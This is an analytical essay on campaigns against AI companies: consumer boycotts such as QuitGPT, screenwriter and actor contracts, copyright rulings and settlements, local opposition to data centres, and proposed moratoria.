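The boycott of Elsevier began in January 2012, when the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would stop working with its journals. He objected to its prices, its practice of selling journals to libraries in large bundles, and its support for several bills. One of them, the Research Works Act, would have stopped US government agencies from requiring free access to research they funded. Researchers joined the boycott through a website called the Cost of Knowledge, where they could pledge not to publish in Elsevier's journals, not to review for them, or not to edit them.

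Thousands had signed the boycott by 27 February, when Elsevier withdrew its support for the Research Works Act and the bill's sponsors abandoned it. The boycott was probably one cause, though the collapse of the Stop Online Piracy Act a month earlier had also made such bills look politically dangerous. Elsevier kept its basic business model, and in 2018 its operating profit was still about 37 per cent of its revenue.

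More than 16,000 researchers eventually signed the pledge. *On the Cost of Knowledge* (2016), by Tom Heyman and colleagues, examined signatories' later publications and found that about 38 per cent had broken their promise not to publish with Elsevier. It estimated that only around 5,000 were clearly still boycotting Elsevier and publishing elsewhere. Some who broke the promise may have had co-authors who chose the journal. A young scientist who needs a permanent job also gives up more by avoiding a famous journal than a shopper does by switching beers.

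Groups sometimes achieved changes that individuals could not. In 2015 the editors of Elsevier's linguistics journal *Lingua* resigned together and started an open access journal, *Glossa*. The University of California, which had been paying Elsevier more than $10 million a year, let its subscription lapse in 2019. Two years later it signed an agreement that made its researchers' papers free to read by default. The 2012 boycott may have built support for this, but the university's size as a customer gave it bargaining power of its own.

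The Software Freedom Conservancy's June 2022 call to leave GitHub has had less success. The Conservancy wanted GitHub and Microsoft to identify the code they had used to train Copilot and to explain why they hadn't trained it on Microsoft's own proprietary programs. It stopped using GitHub for its own work and told new member projects to plan their departure.

There is no reliable count of the projects that left GitHub. The company reported 100 million users in early 2023 and more than 180 million in late 2025. Codeberg and SourceHut were good alternatives for storing code, but most contributors already had GitHub accounts, so a project that moved could lose some of them. The developers of the Zig programming language moved to Codeberg in November 2025. They complained about GitHub's enthusiasm for AI and also said the service had become unreliable.

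### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

QuitGPT is the largest boycott of an AI company so far. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started the boycott after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. QuitGPT said on its website in February 2026 that it would stop when OpenAI's executives promised to stop donating to Trump, Republicans and their own political fund.

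The site also blamed OpenAI for helping immigration enforcement, worsening users' mental illness and damaging the environment, but it didn't mention artists or training data. So the best-known left-leaning boycott of an AI company had little to do with copyright, although some participants may have cared about it.

The campaign grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a non-profit for technology whistleblowers, the organisers added a demand that OpenAI bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They said they were "not an anti-AI movement".

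Reports of QuitGPT's size have mixed several kinds of action. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) gave a total that included people who had only shared a message. The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) reported that four million people had signed a petition. But Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) quoted the campaign's explanation that the four million came from website signatures, social media shares and app data.

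| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | Early pledges from people who had cancelled or said they would | TechRadar |
| 700,000 | Pledges to cancel in February 2026 | The New Arab |
| 1.5 million | Actions by early March, including cancelling and sharing messages | Farrant |
| 4 million | Signatures, shares and app data by June | Tom's Guide |
| 4.5 million | People who joined through social media or the petition | *Raving Against the Machine* |
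| 200,000 | The organisers' estimate of subscriptions cancelled because of them | *Raving Against the Machine* |

Only the last figure measures lost subscriptions, and Psst.org hadn't verified it. The introduction to the same interview nevertheless said the campaign had mobilised over four million people to cancel.

The best outside evidence comes from the app-data company Sensor Tower. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. One-star reviews rose even faster. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

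The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent that Saturday, but part of that was the usual weekend drop, and Lee put the fall from a week earlier at 2 per cent. Its worldwide daily users rose by 3 per cent on the Monday. Lee also noted that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and the figures for deletions are percentages that don't show how many people deleted it.

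The Pentagon deal better explains the sudden rise in deletions than QuitGPT itself, which had been running for about a month without a comparable surge. The organisers helped publicise the deal and gave angry users something simple to do. They credited public pressure for OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's admission that he had handled the deal badly. But when the interviewer asked what they had achieved, they didn't mention any promise about donations.

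OpenAI's revenue has since grown quickly, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The newspaper credited new models, lower prices and software that automates work. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* described this as a recovery from slower growth. The boycott clearly didn't push the company "over the edge", as QuitGPT had hoped on its website. It could have contributed to the slower growth, but nobody outside the company can tell how much faster revenue would have grown without it.

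The organisers also say they reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so there was no market price to fall. In November the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Other boycotts have had similarly modest effects on companies. Resist and Unsubscribe, a campaign against technology companies that its organisers consider too close to Trump, asked people to cancel services such as Amazon Prime and later endorsed QuitGPT. In 2025 the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would be "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Users posted videos of themselves deleting the app, and the chief executive softened his statement within weeks. That summer Duolingo still had about 40 per cent more daily users than a year earlier.

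### How many subscribers would have to leave

It is hard to hurt OpenAI by cancelling subscriptions, as a rough look at its revenue shows. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese summary of American reports, says that consumers and businesses each supplied about half of OpenAI's $10 billion in third-quarter revenue. OpenAI had nearly 100 million paying users. By late August, its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, or about $250 million a quarter.

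If all the advertising money counts as consumer revenue and all 100 million paying users are individual subscribers, subscriptions bring in $4.75 billion a quarter, or 47.5 per cent of total revenue. If they all pay the same, each subscriber pays $47.50 a quarter, or about $16 a month.

The share of subscribers who must leave equals the share of revenue that the boycotters want to remove, divided by 0.475. Removing 10 per cent of revenue, for example, requires about 21 per cent of subscribers to leave (0.10 ÷ 0.475).

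| Share of OpenAI's revenue to remove | Share of subscribers who must leave | Number of subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.1 million |
| 5% | 10.5% | 10.5 million |
| 10% | 21% | 21 million |
| 25% | 53% | 53 million |

The QuitGPT campaign claims 200,000 cancellations, which would cost OpenAI $9.5 million a quarter, or about 0.1 per cent of its revenue. If all 4.5 million people who joined the campaign had been subscribers and had cancelled, the loss would have been about 2 per cent. Even if every subscriber left, OpenAI would keep more than half its revenue.

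Most of the people in that count probably never paid, since ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and the great majority use it for free. When free users leave, OpenAI loses some advertising revenue but also saves the cost of answering them. OpenAI had fewer subscribers in the spring than in the autumn, so 200,000 cancellations would have been a slightly larger share of the total then. But it added about 22 million paying users in the third quarter, which is more than 200,000 a day.

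Suppose 10.5 million subscribers leave and eight in ten of them pay a rival the same price. OpenAI loses about $500 million a quarter, but its rivals gain $400 million, so AI companies as a group lose only $100 million. If all of them switch, the group loses nothing. QuitGPT would accept that outcome because it wants to punish OpenAI, and its website suggested Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among the alternatives. Moving to Claude makes less sense for someone who objects to AI companies using books without permission, since Anthropic had also downloaded pirated books.

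Business customers are a more promising target because a single decision can remove a lot of revenue. The QuitGPT organisers said that someone at the University of Edinburgh had collected 500 signatures on a petition to cancel a university contract worth over a million dollars a year. By the assumptions above, that contract is worth about as much as 5,300 individual subscriptions. However, the university could spend the same money with another AI company.

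The calculation leaves out publicity, which King found more important than lost sales. It also omits the effect on OpenAI's employees, who may dislike working for a company their friends are boycotting. The organisers say some technology workers have considered leaving their jobs to join the campaign. If OpenAI changed its conduct to keep its staff, the boycott's influence wouldn't be visible in its revenue figures.

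### Changing a company and stopping a technology

The historian Rutger Bregman has made the best-known argument for QuitGPT. In an extract in Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), he argued that the great boycotts of the past succeeded because ordinary people could easily buy another brand of coffee or beer. This is good advice for changing one company's conduct. GoDaddy's customers could easily switch, and the company could meet their demand in a day. But Amazon kept its patent even though its customers could also switch easily, because the patent was worth more to Amazon than a position on someone else's bill was to GoDaddy.

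Stopping people from using a technology altogether is much harder. The environmentalist Cecile doubts that people can boycott AI out of existence, though she calls the urge to refuse it "understandable, laudable" and accepts that refusal might help. She wants people to adapt to AI's existence even if they never use it themselves.

The evidence mostly supports her doubts. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in one quarter, and an employer who finds AI profitable has little reason to care that some consumers dislike it. A company that gave up AI on principle could be undersold, as the Nottingham hosiers were when they paid the old rates.

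In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called for a general boycott in September, after researchers at leading AI companies admitted that they had no adequate plan for controlling much more capable systems. He would end the boycott once developers could make their systems reliable. He had hoped that Congress would act, and he described a boycott as a last resort.

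Unlike QuitGPT, a boycott of the whole AI industry gives no single company a way to win customers back by behaving better than its competitors. Marcus's condition is also hard to meet, since he believes language models are unreliable by design. He accepts that the United States would need an agreement with China, which consumers can't negotiate.

A boycott can still build support for a law. In 1791 and 1792, British opponents of the slave trade stopped eating sugar from the West Indies. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people took part, including many women, who could not vote or sit in Parliament. The boycott didn't ruin the planters, and Parliament didn't abolish the trade until 1807. But it gave people a way to discuss slavery at home and act on their beliefs. It is impossible to know how much sooner, if at all, abolition came because of it.

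Opponents of AI can also maintain spaces that exclude it, as some free software projects have done by banning it. In June 2024, after Meta said it would train AI on public Instagram posts, many artists moved to Cara, a portfolio site that doesn't allow AI-generated images. Cara grew from about 40,000 to 650,000 users in roughly a week, and its founder, the photographer Jingna Zhang, then received a bill of about $96,000 from its hosting company. The move had no visible effect on Meta's plans, but Cara gave artists somewhere else to show their work.

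Some supporters of a substitute want AI that the public controls. Voxeurop argues that AI can serve progressive aims if everyone has access to the knowledge built into it. PNG is an encouraging precedent, but a few volunteers could design an image format in their spare time. Training a leading AI model takes far more money and equipment, so a public alternative would probably need funding from a government or a large group of universities.

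## Strikes, lawsuits and local campaigns against AI

Opponents of AI who can halt expensive projects have obtained more than boycotters have, though often not what they first asked for. Screenwriters can stop production of a television series, and a town council can refuse permission for a building worth billions of dollars, while someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription costs OpenAI very little.

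### The screenwriters' contract of 2023

In contract negotiations with the Hollywood studios in spring 2023, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), a union, sought to stop AI from writing or rewriting scripts, prevent studios from treating AI output as source material, and keep members' scripts out of AI training. The studios refused and offered an annual meeting about technology instead, according to a comparison of proposals and results that the WGA (2023) published after its 148-day strike. AI was one of several disputes, and the law firm DLA Piper (2023) reported that the deal also brought gains on wages, streaming payments and health contributions.

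Under the 2023 contract's main AI clause, a program isn't a writer and its text isn't "literary material", the industry's term for scripts and similar work. A studio may still have a chatbot draft a screenplay and then hire someone to fix it. A rewrite normally pays less than a new screenplay, and the rewriter may have to share the credit that determines later payments. But when the draft is a chatbot's, the studio must pay and credit the person it hires as the first writer, so it saves little by starting with a machine's draft.

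Under another clause, writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to. Studios must also tell writers when they give them AI-produced material, because otherwise writers couldn't claim the pay and credit they are due. Each studio must meet the guild twice a year to discuss how it uses AI.

The guild only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already forbids training AI on writers' work. Studios usually own the scripts they commission, so most screenwriters can't sue an AI company over them. Henerson (2026), in the guild's magazine, describes the guild's effort to get the studios to "come off the sidelines" and sue. Disney and Universal did sue the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, but they also had their own characters to protect.

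There is little public evidence that studios obey these clauses. Studios keep unproduced scripts confidential, and a writer may not recognise an AI-generated draft unless told. The guild and the studios also settle most disputes in private. When members ratified the next contract, Tom Fontana, president of the guild's eastern branch, said in a WGA statement that the guild would now turn to enforcement and "monitor the industry trends around streaming and AI".

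Journalists have better evidence that an AI clause can be enforced. The union contract at the news site Politico required the company to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would affect members' work. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract by publishing AI summaries of live events and selling subscribers an AI report-writing tool. Unlike a studio's first drafts, these products were public, so the union could prove the breach.

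### Actors' agreements and the 2026 renewals

For actors, the problem is that a studio can copy their faces and voices. SAG-AFTRA, the main American actors' union, struck for 118 days in 2023 and won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made versions of real performers. A studio must describe how it plans to use a replica and get the actor's consent. If the replica replaces work the actor would have done on that production, the studio generally has to pay the actor for the days that work would have taken.

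The union won less protection against synthetic performers, which are generated by AI and don't depict any particular person. The 2023 contract mainly required studios to notify the union and bargain over them. Video game performers then struck for almost a year, until summer 2025, and won similar consent rules for replicas, along with the right to suspend that consent during a strike.

The actors' 2025 contract for advertisements restricts training more clearly than the screenwriters' contract does. According to SAG-AFTRA, companies can't train AI on performers' data without consent, and they must pay one and a half times the normal session fee if they use a replica to generate a performance. The higher fee should keep advertisers from using replicas to pay actors less, though they may still prefer replicas for convenience.

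Both unions renewed their film and television contracts in 2026 without another strike. The writers reached what Fortune (2026) called a "surprise four-year tentative agreement" after about three weeks of talks. It kept the 2023 terms and added one on training. According to the WGA's summary, studios must notify the guild in writing if they license members' work to train a commercial system that creates new material. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

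The guild still can't block such a licence or demand a fixed share of the money. Its main aim in 2026 was to rescue its health fund, and the deal is expected to add at least $321 million to that fund. The contract also runs until May 2030, so the guild will have to wait a long time to bargain over AI again.

The actors made more progress on synthetic performers. RedShark News reports that their new contract requires a producer to show that a synthetic performer offers "significant additional value" before using it in place of a live actor or that actor's replica. An arbitrator can settle disputes, so the first few decisions will largely determine what the phrase means. The rule would be nearly useless if arbitrators counted lower costs as added value.

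TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes a similar mix of AI rules and help for benefit funds. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, 91.42 per cent of voting members approved the deal, but turnout was only 19.25 per cent, so fewer than one member in five voted for it.

### Two judges' views of AI training

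William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, federal judges in the same California district, ruled two days apart in June 2025. Both thought training a language model was a highly transformative use of books, but they disagreed about how much weight to give the competition these models create for authors.

Anthropic wanted Alsup to treat all its copying as part of training. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), he considered three uses separately:

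- Training was fair use. Alsup assumed that the models had memorised books almost word for word, but the authors didn't claim that Claude had given any of that text to users.
- Scanning was also fair. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and thrown away the paper after scanning, so each digital copy replaced one it owned.
- Building a permanent library from pirate sites was not fair. Anthropic kept those books even when it had decided never to train on them.

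Alsup compared competition from AI to competition from schoolchildren who learn to write well by reading books. Chhabria, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called this comparison "inapt" in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) because one person with a model can produce countless books with very little effort. He thought machine-written biographies of Lyndon Johnson might not hurt sales of Robert Caro's famous biography but could ruin sales of lesser-known ones.

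Chhabria still ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued had presented no evidence of such harm. They had argued instead that Meta's model could repeat short passages from their books, and that they had lost the chance to sell licences for training. He found the passages too short to matter. He and Alsup agreed that copyright doesn't entitle authors to a market in training licences. Otherwise a copyright owner could defeat any claim of fair use by pointing to the unpaid licence fee.

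This was a serious defeat for the idea that an AI company owes authors money simply because it trained on their work. Chhabria thought authors could still win by proving that a model's output reduces their sales, but his discussion of that argument didn't decide the case and doesn't bind other judges.

### Who receives the $1.5 billion

The authors had a much stronger claim over piracy. In July 2025 Alsup let three writers represent everyone who owned the copyright in a large set of the pirated books. If a jury found that Anthropic had infringed wilfully, it could have awarded between $750 and $150,000 per book. For the 482,460 works eventually on the list, the total would have been between about $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to settle in August.

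Anthropic's class action settlement paid nothing for most of the seven million copies the company had pirated. Some were duplicates, and a book also needed a standard identification number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Many foreign and self-published writers never register, as Writer Beware's guide for authors, *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), points out. The judge refused requests from two Italian publishers and others to widen the list of eligible books.

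Publishers share the settlement money with authors. Alsup had insisted that the case include everyone who owned the relevant rights, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). For most trade books, the author and publisher split the money equally by default. Educational authors' shares depend on their contracts, which can give them much less, although TAA's *Macmillan Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works* reports that Macmillan, a large publisher, chose to offer them half.

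*Status Report* (2026), by the authors' lawyers at Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, lists 449,731 claimed works and projects a first payment of $2,203.56 for each. Anthropic still owes $450 million plus interest, which should add roughly $930 per work after legal fees. A novelist who splits the money equally would get a little under $1,600 per work across both payments. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website said in November that the first payments should go out in the week of the 23rd.

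The judge cut the lawyers' fee to about $101.5 million, after they had first requested $300 million. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), each of the three named authors received $15,000. Writers whose books aren't on the settlement's list can still sue, and some have.

Anthropic had to destroy its pirated files but could keep its models. Authors gave up their claims over past copying and training, but not over Claude's output or anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The settlement didn't license future training, but under Alsup's ruling Anthropic may not need a licence, because it can buy books and scan them. Many of the books it bought were second-hand, so their authors earned nothing from those sales. The $1.5 billion settlement was less than 1 per cent of the company's valuation that autumn.

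### Later rulings and settlements

Copyright owners won their first appeal over AI training in September 2026, when three judges upheld the ruling against Ross Intelligence for its use of Westlaw's legal summaries. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's use of the summaries wasn't fair use because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a very similar purpose.

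Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called this the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. However, the judges stressed that Ross's tool wasn't generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expected other litigants to test how far the reasoning extends. A model that writes poems, emails and code doesn't replace a novel as directly as Ross's product would have replaced Westlaw.

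Some writers disliked the result. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the judges had misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect a statement if there are very few ways to express its idea, as may be true of a point of law. This victory for copyright did little for creative workers, since it went to a large information company over a start-up that had already closed.

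The programmers who sued over Copilot lost their own appeal two weeks earlier, on different grounds. According to slides by the law professor Contreras (2026), the authors' case against Meta was heading for trial in Chhabria's court on other issues, and nobody had yet been able to appeal his fair use ruling. The combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York could matter more. In October the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief there arguing that companies now routinely buy licences for training and that judges should count lost fees as harm. If the New York judge agrees, he will be departing from Alsup and Chhabria, who both sided with the companies on lost fees.

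ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) listed 138 copyright suits against AI companies as of 29 August 2026. It also recorded that two of the three major record labels had settled with the maker of Udio, and one with Suno. After Universal Music settled, Udio stopped letting users download the songs they generated and began work on a licensed service. The labels won payment and some control over the product. Musicians' share of the money depends on their contracts with the labels.

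### Local campaigns against data centres

Building a large data centre is harder to keep secret than copying books, because the company may need a council to rezone farmland, a utility to supply as much electricity as a small city uses, and sometimes water or a tax break. Each decision gives residents a chance to object before construction begins.

Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted $98 billion blocked or delayed in the next three months. These totals use developers' announced costs, and some of the delayed projects will still go ahead. The company that runs the tracker sells security research to the AI industry, so it has a reason to take the threat seriously.

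A local victory can change a project without stopping it. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a desert data centre that residents feared would use too much water. The developer kept the site outside the city, changed the cooling system to use far less water and arranged to buy electricity from the local utility.

Two months later, Microsoft dropped a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, but kept building a much larger complex in neighbouring Mount Pleasant. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis shortly before councillors were due to vote. In Virginia, homeowners persuaded a judge to cancel the rezoning for one of the world's largest planned data centre complexes because the county hadn't given proper public notice.

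Residents' main complaint was often electricity prices, and most of their complaints had little to do with AI training. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states, holds auctions to make sure it will have enough power stations. Its independent monitor estimated that demand from existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26, which customers pay through their bills.

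Data centres don't always raise electricity prices, though. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that average prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster from 2019 to 2024, since more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. That may change where demand grows faster than utilities can add power stations and lines.

Water use also varies greatly by location. In The Dalles, a small Oregon city, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water supply in 2021. The city had gone to court to keep such figures from a newspaper, but later released them. In Santiago, Chile, residents fought a Google data centre over its water use during a long drought. After an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit in 2024, Google said it would start the project over with air cooling.

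Many people in the local campaigns against data centres aren't on the left. In its first study, Data Center Watch found that 55 per cent of the elected officials who opposed projects were Republicans. Conservative landowners trying to save farmland have campaigned alongside environmentalists who want to reduce carbon emissions. These groups can oppose the same data centre even if they would disagree about whether artists deserve payment.

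Campaigners have also changed who pays for electricity. In Georgia, two Democrats won seats on the state's utility regulator in November 2025 after campaigning on power bills. Ohio's regulator had already ordered large new data centres served by one utility to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests for power from that utility then fell by more than half, probably because developers had been reserving power for projects they might never build. In January 2026, after losing several local fights, Microsoft promised to cover its data centres' full electricity costs and to stop asking for local property tax cuts.

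### Moratoria, from St. Charles to Congress

In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, paused all new data centres for one year. It was one of the first American cities to do so, and many towns and counties followed. A pause gives officials time to write rules on noise, water and power, and they may then allow construction under those rules.

In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide pause on large data centres. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project planned for a former paper mill. The same month, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, required the city to ask them before granting large tax incentives. The measure came too late to stop the data centre that had prompted it. Each of the local restrictions that voters approved in November covered only one community.

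In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, shortly after more than 200 environmental groups made a similar demand. He was worried about electricity bills, but also about mass unemployment and the power of a few billionaires. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment.

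Congress hasn't passed the data centre bill. A national construction ban would close the gap that Microsoft used in Wisconsin, though companies could still build abroad. In September, Sanders later proposed a pause on advanced AI, which would restrict what companies may develop rather than the buildings they need.

### Attacks on equipment

Few attackers have damaged AI equipment. Crowds burned Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2024 and in Los Angeles during the 2025 protests against immigration raids. Waymo temporarily suspended some services.

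The most serious attacks connected with AI were on Berlin's electricity supply. In September 2025 arsonists cut off power to about 50,000 customers. An anonymous statement named a nearby technology park as the target, chosen partly for its work on AI and weapons. In January 2026 another arson attack left about 45,000 homes without power, some for days in freezing weather. The far-left Volcano Group claimed responsibility and condemned AI's energy use.

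Federal prosecutors took over the January case, and the government offered a reward of €1 million for information. Weeks later the German parliament passed a law to protect essential infrastructure, which ministers had begun planning before the attack. The Berlin arsonists mainly harmed people who had no say over data centres, whereas the Luddites broke the machines they objected to and many of their neighbours protected them.

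### Changing the terms and limiting growth

| Tactic | Demand | Result | Source of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters' strike, 2023 | No AI-written scripts and no training on members' work | Pay, credit and disclosure rules; training left open | Studios needed scripts |
| Actors' strikes and contracts | Control over replicas and synthetic performers | Consent and pay for replicas; a test for synthetic performers | Studios needed performers |
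| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Payment for pirated copies and for training | $1.5 billion for pirated books; training found fair | The risk of huge damages at trial |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Payment for training | Meta won on training | Little, because the authors had no evidence of lost sales |
| Local data centre campaigns | Rejection of a project, or lower costs for residents | Some projects cancelled, many moved or redesigned | Permits, power and water |
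| National moratorium | No new AI data centres until Congress acts | No law so far | Votes in Congress |
| Arson in Berlin | Less energy for technology companies | Blackouts and tighter security | Disruption, with harm to bystanders |

Strikes and lawsuits have mostly changed the terms on which companies use AI. Studios can use it if they follow the contracts, and Anthropic can train on books if it buys copies. Judge Chhabria noted that even a company that loses on fair use will often just have to pay for a licence. These costs could slow a small developer but are modest for the largest ones.

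The unions' rules also cover only people whom employers still need. If a studio can attract an audience without union members, a strike will put much less pressure on it. The AI clauses are meant to prevent this by making replacement less profitable, but they can't bind a new company that hasn't signed the contract and makes whole films with AI.

Data centre campaigns are the only form of resistance described here that has directly limited the industry's growth, so far mainly in particular places. Ireland shows how a wider limit could work. From 2021 its grid operator largely stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin because it feared power shortages, and developers could not avoid the restriction by moving to a nearby suburb. The regulator began to reopen the grid in late 2025, on condition that new data centres provide generators or batteries to match their demand.
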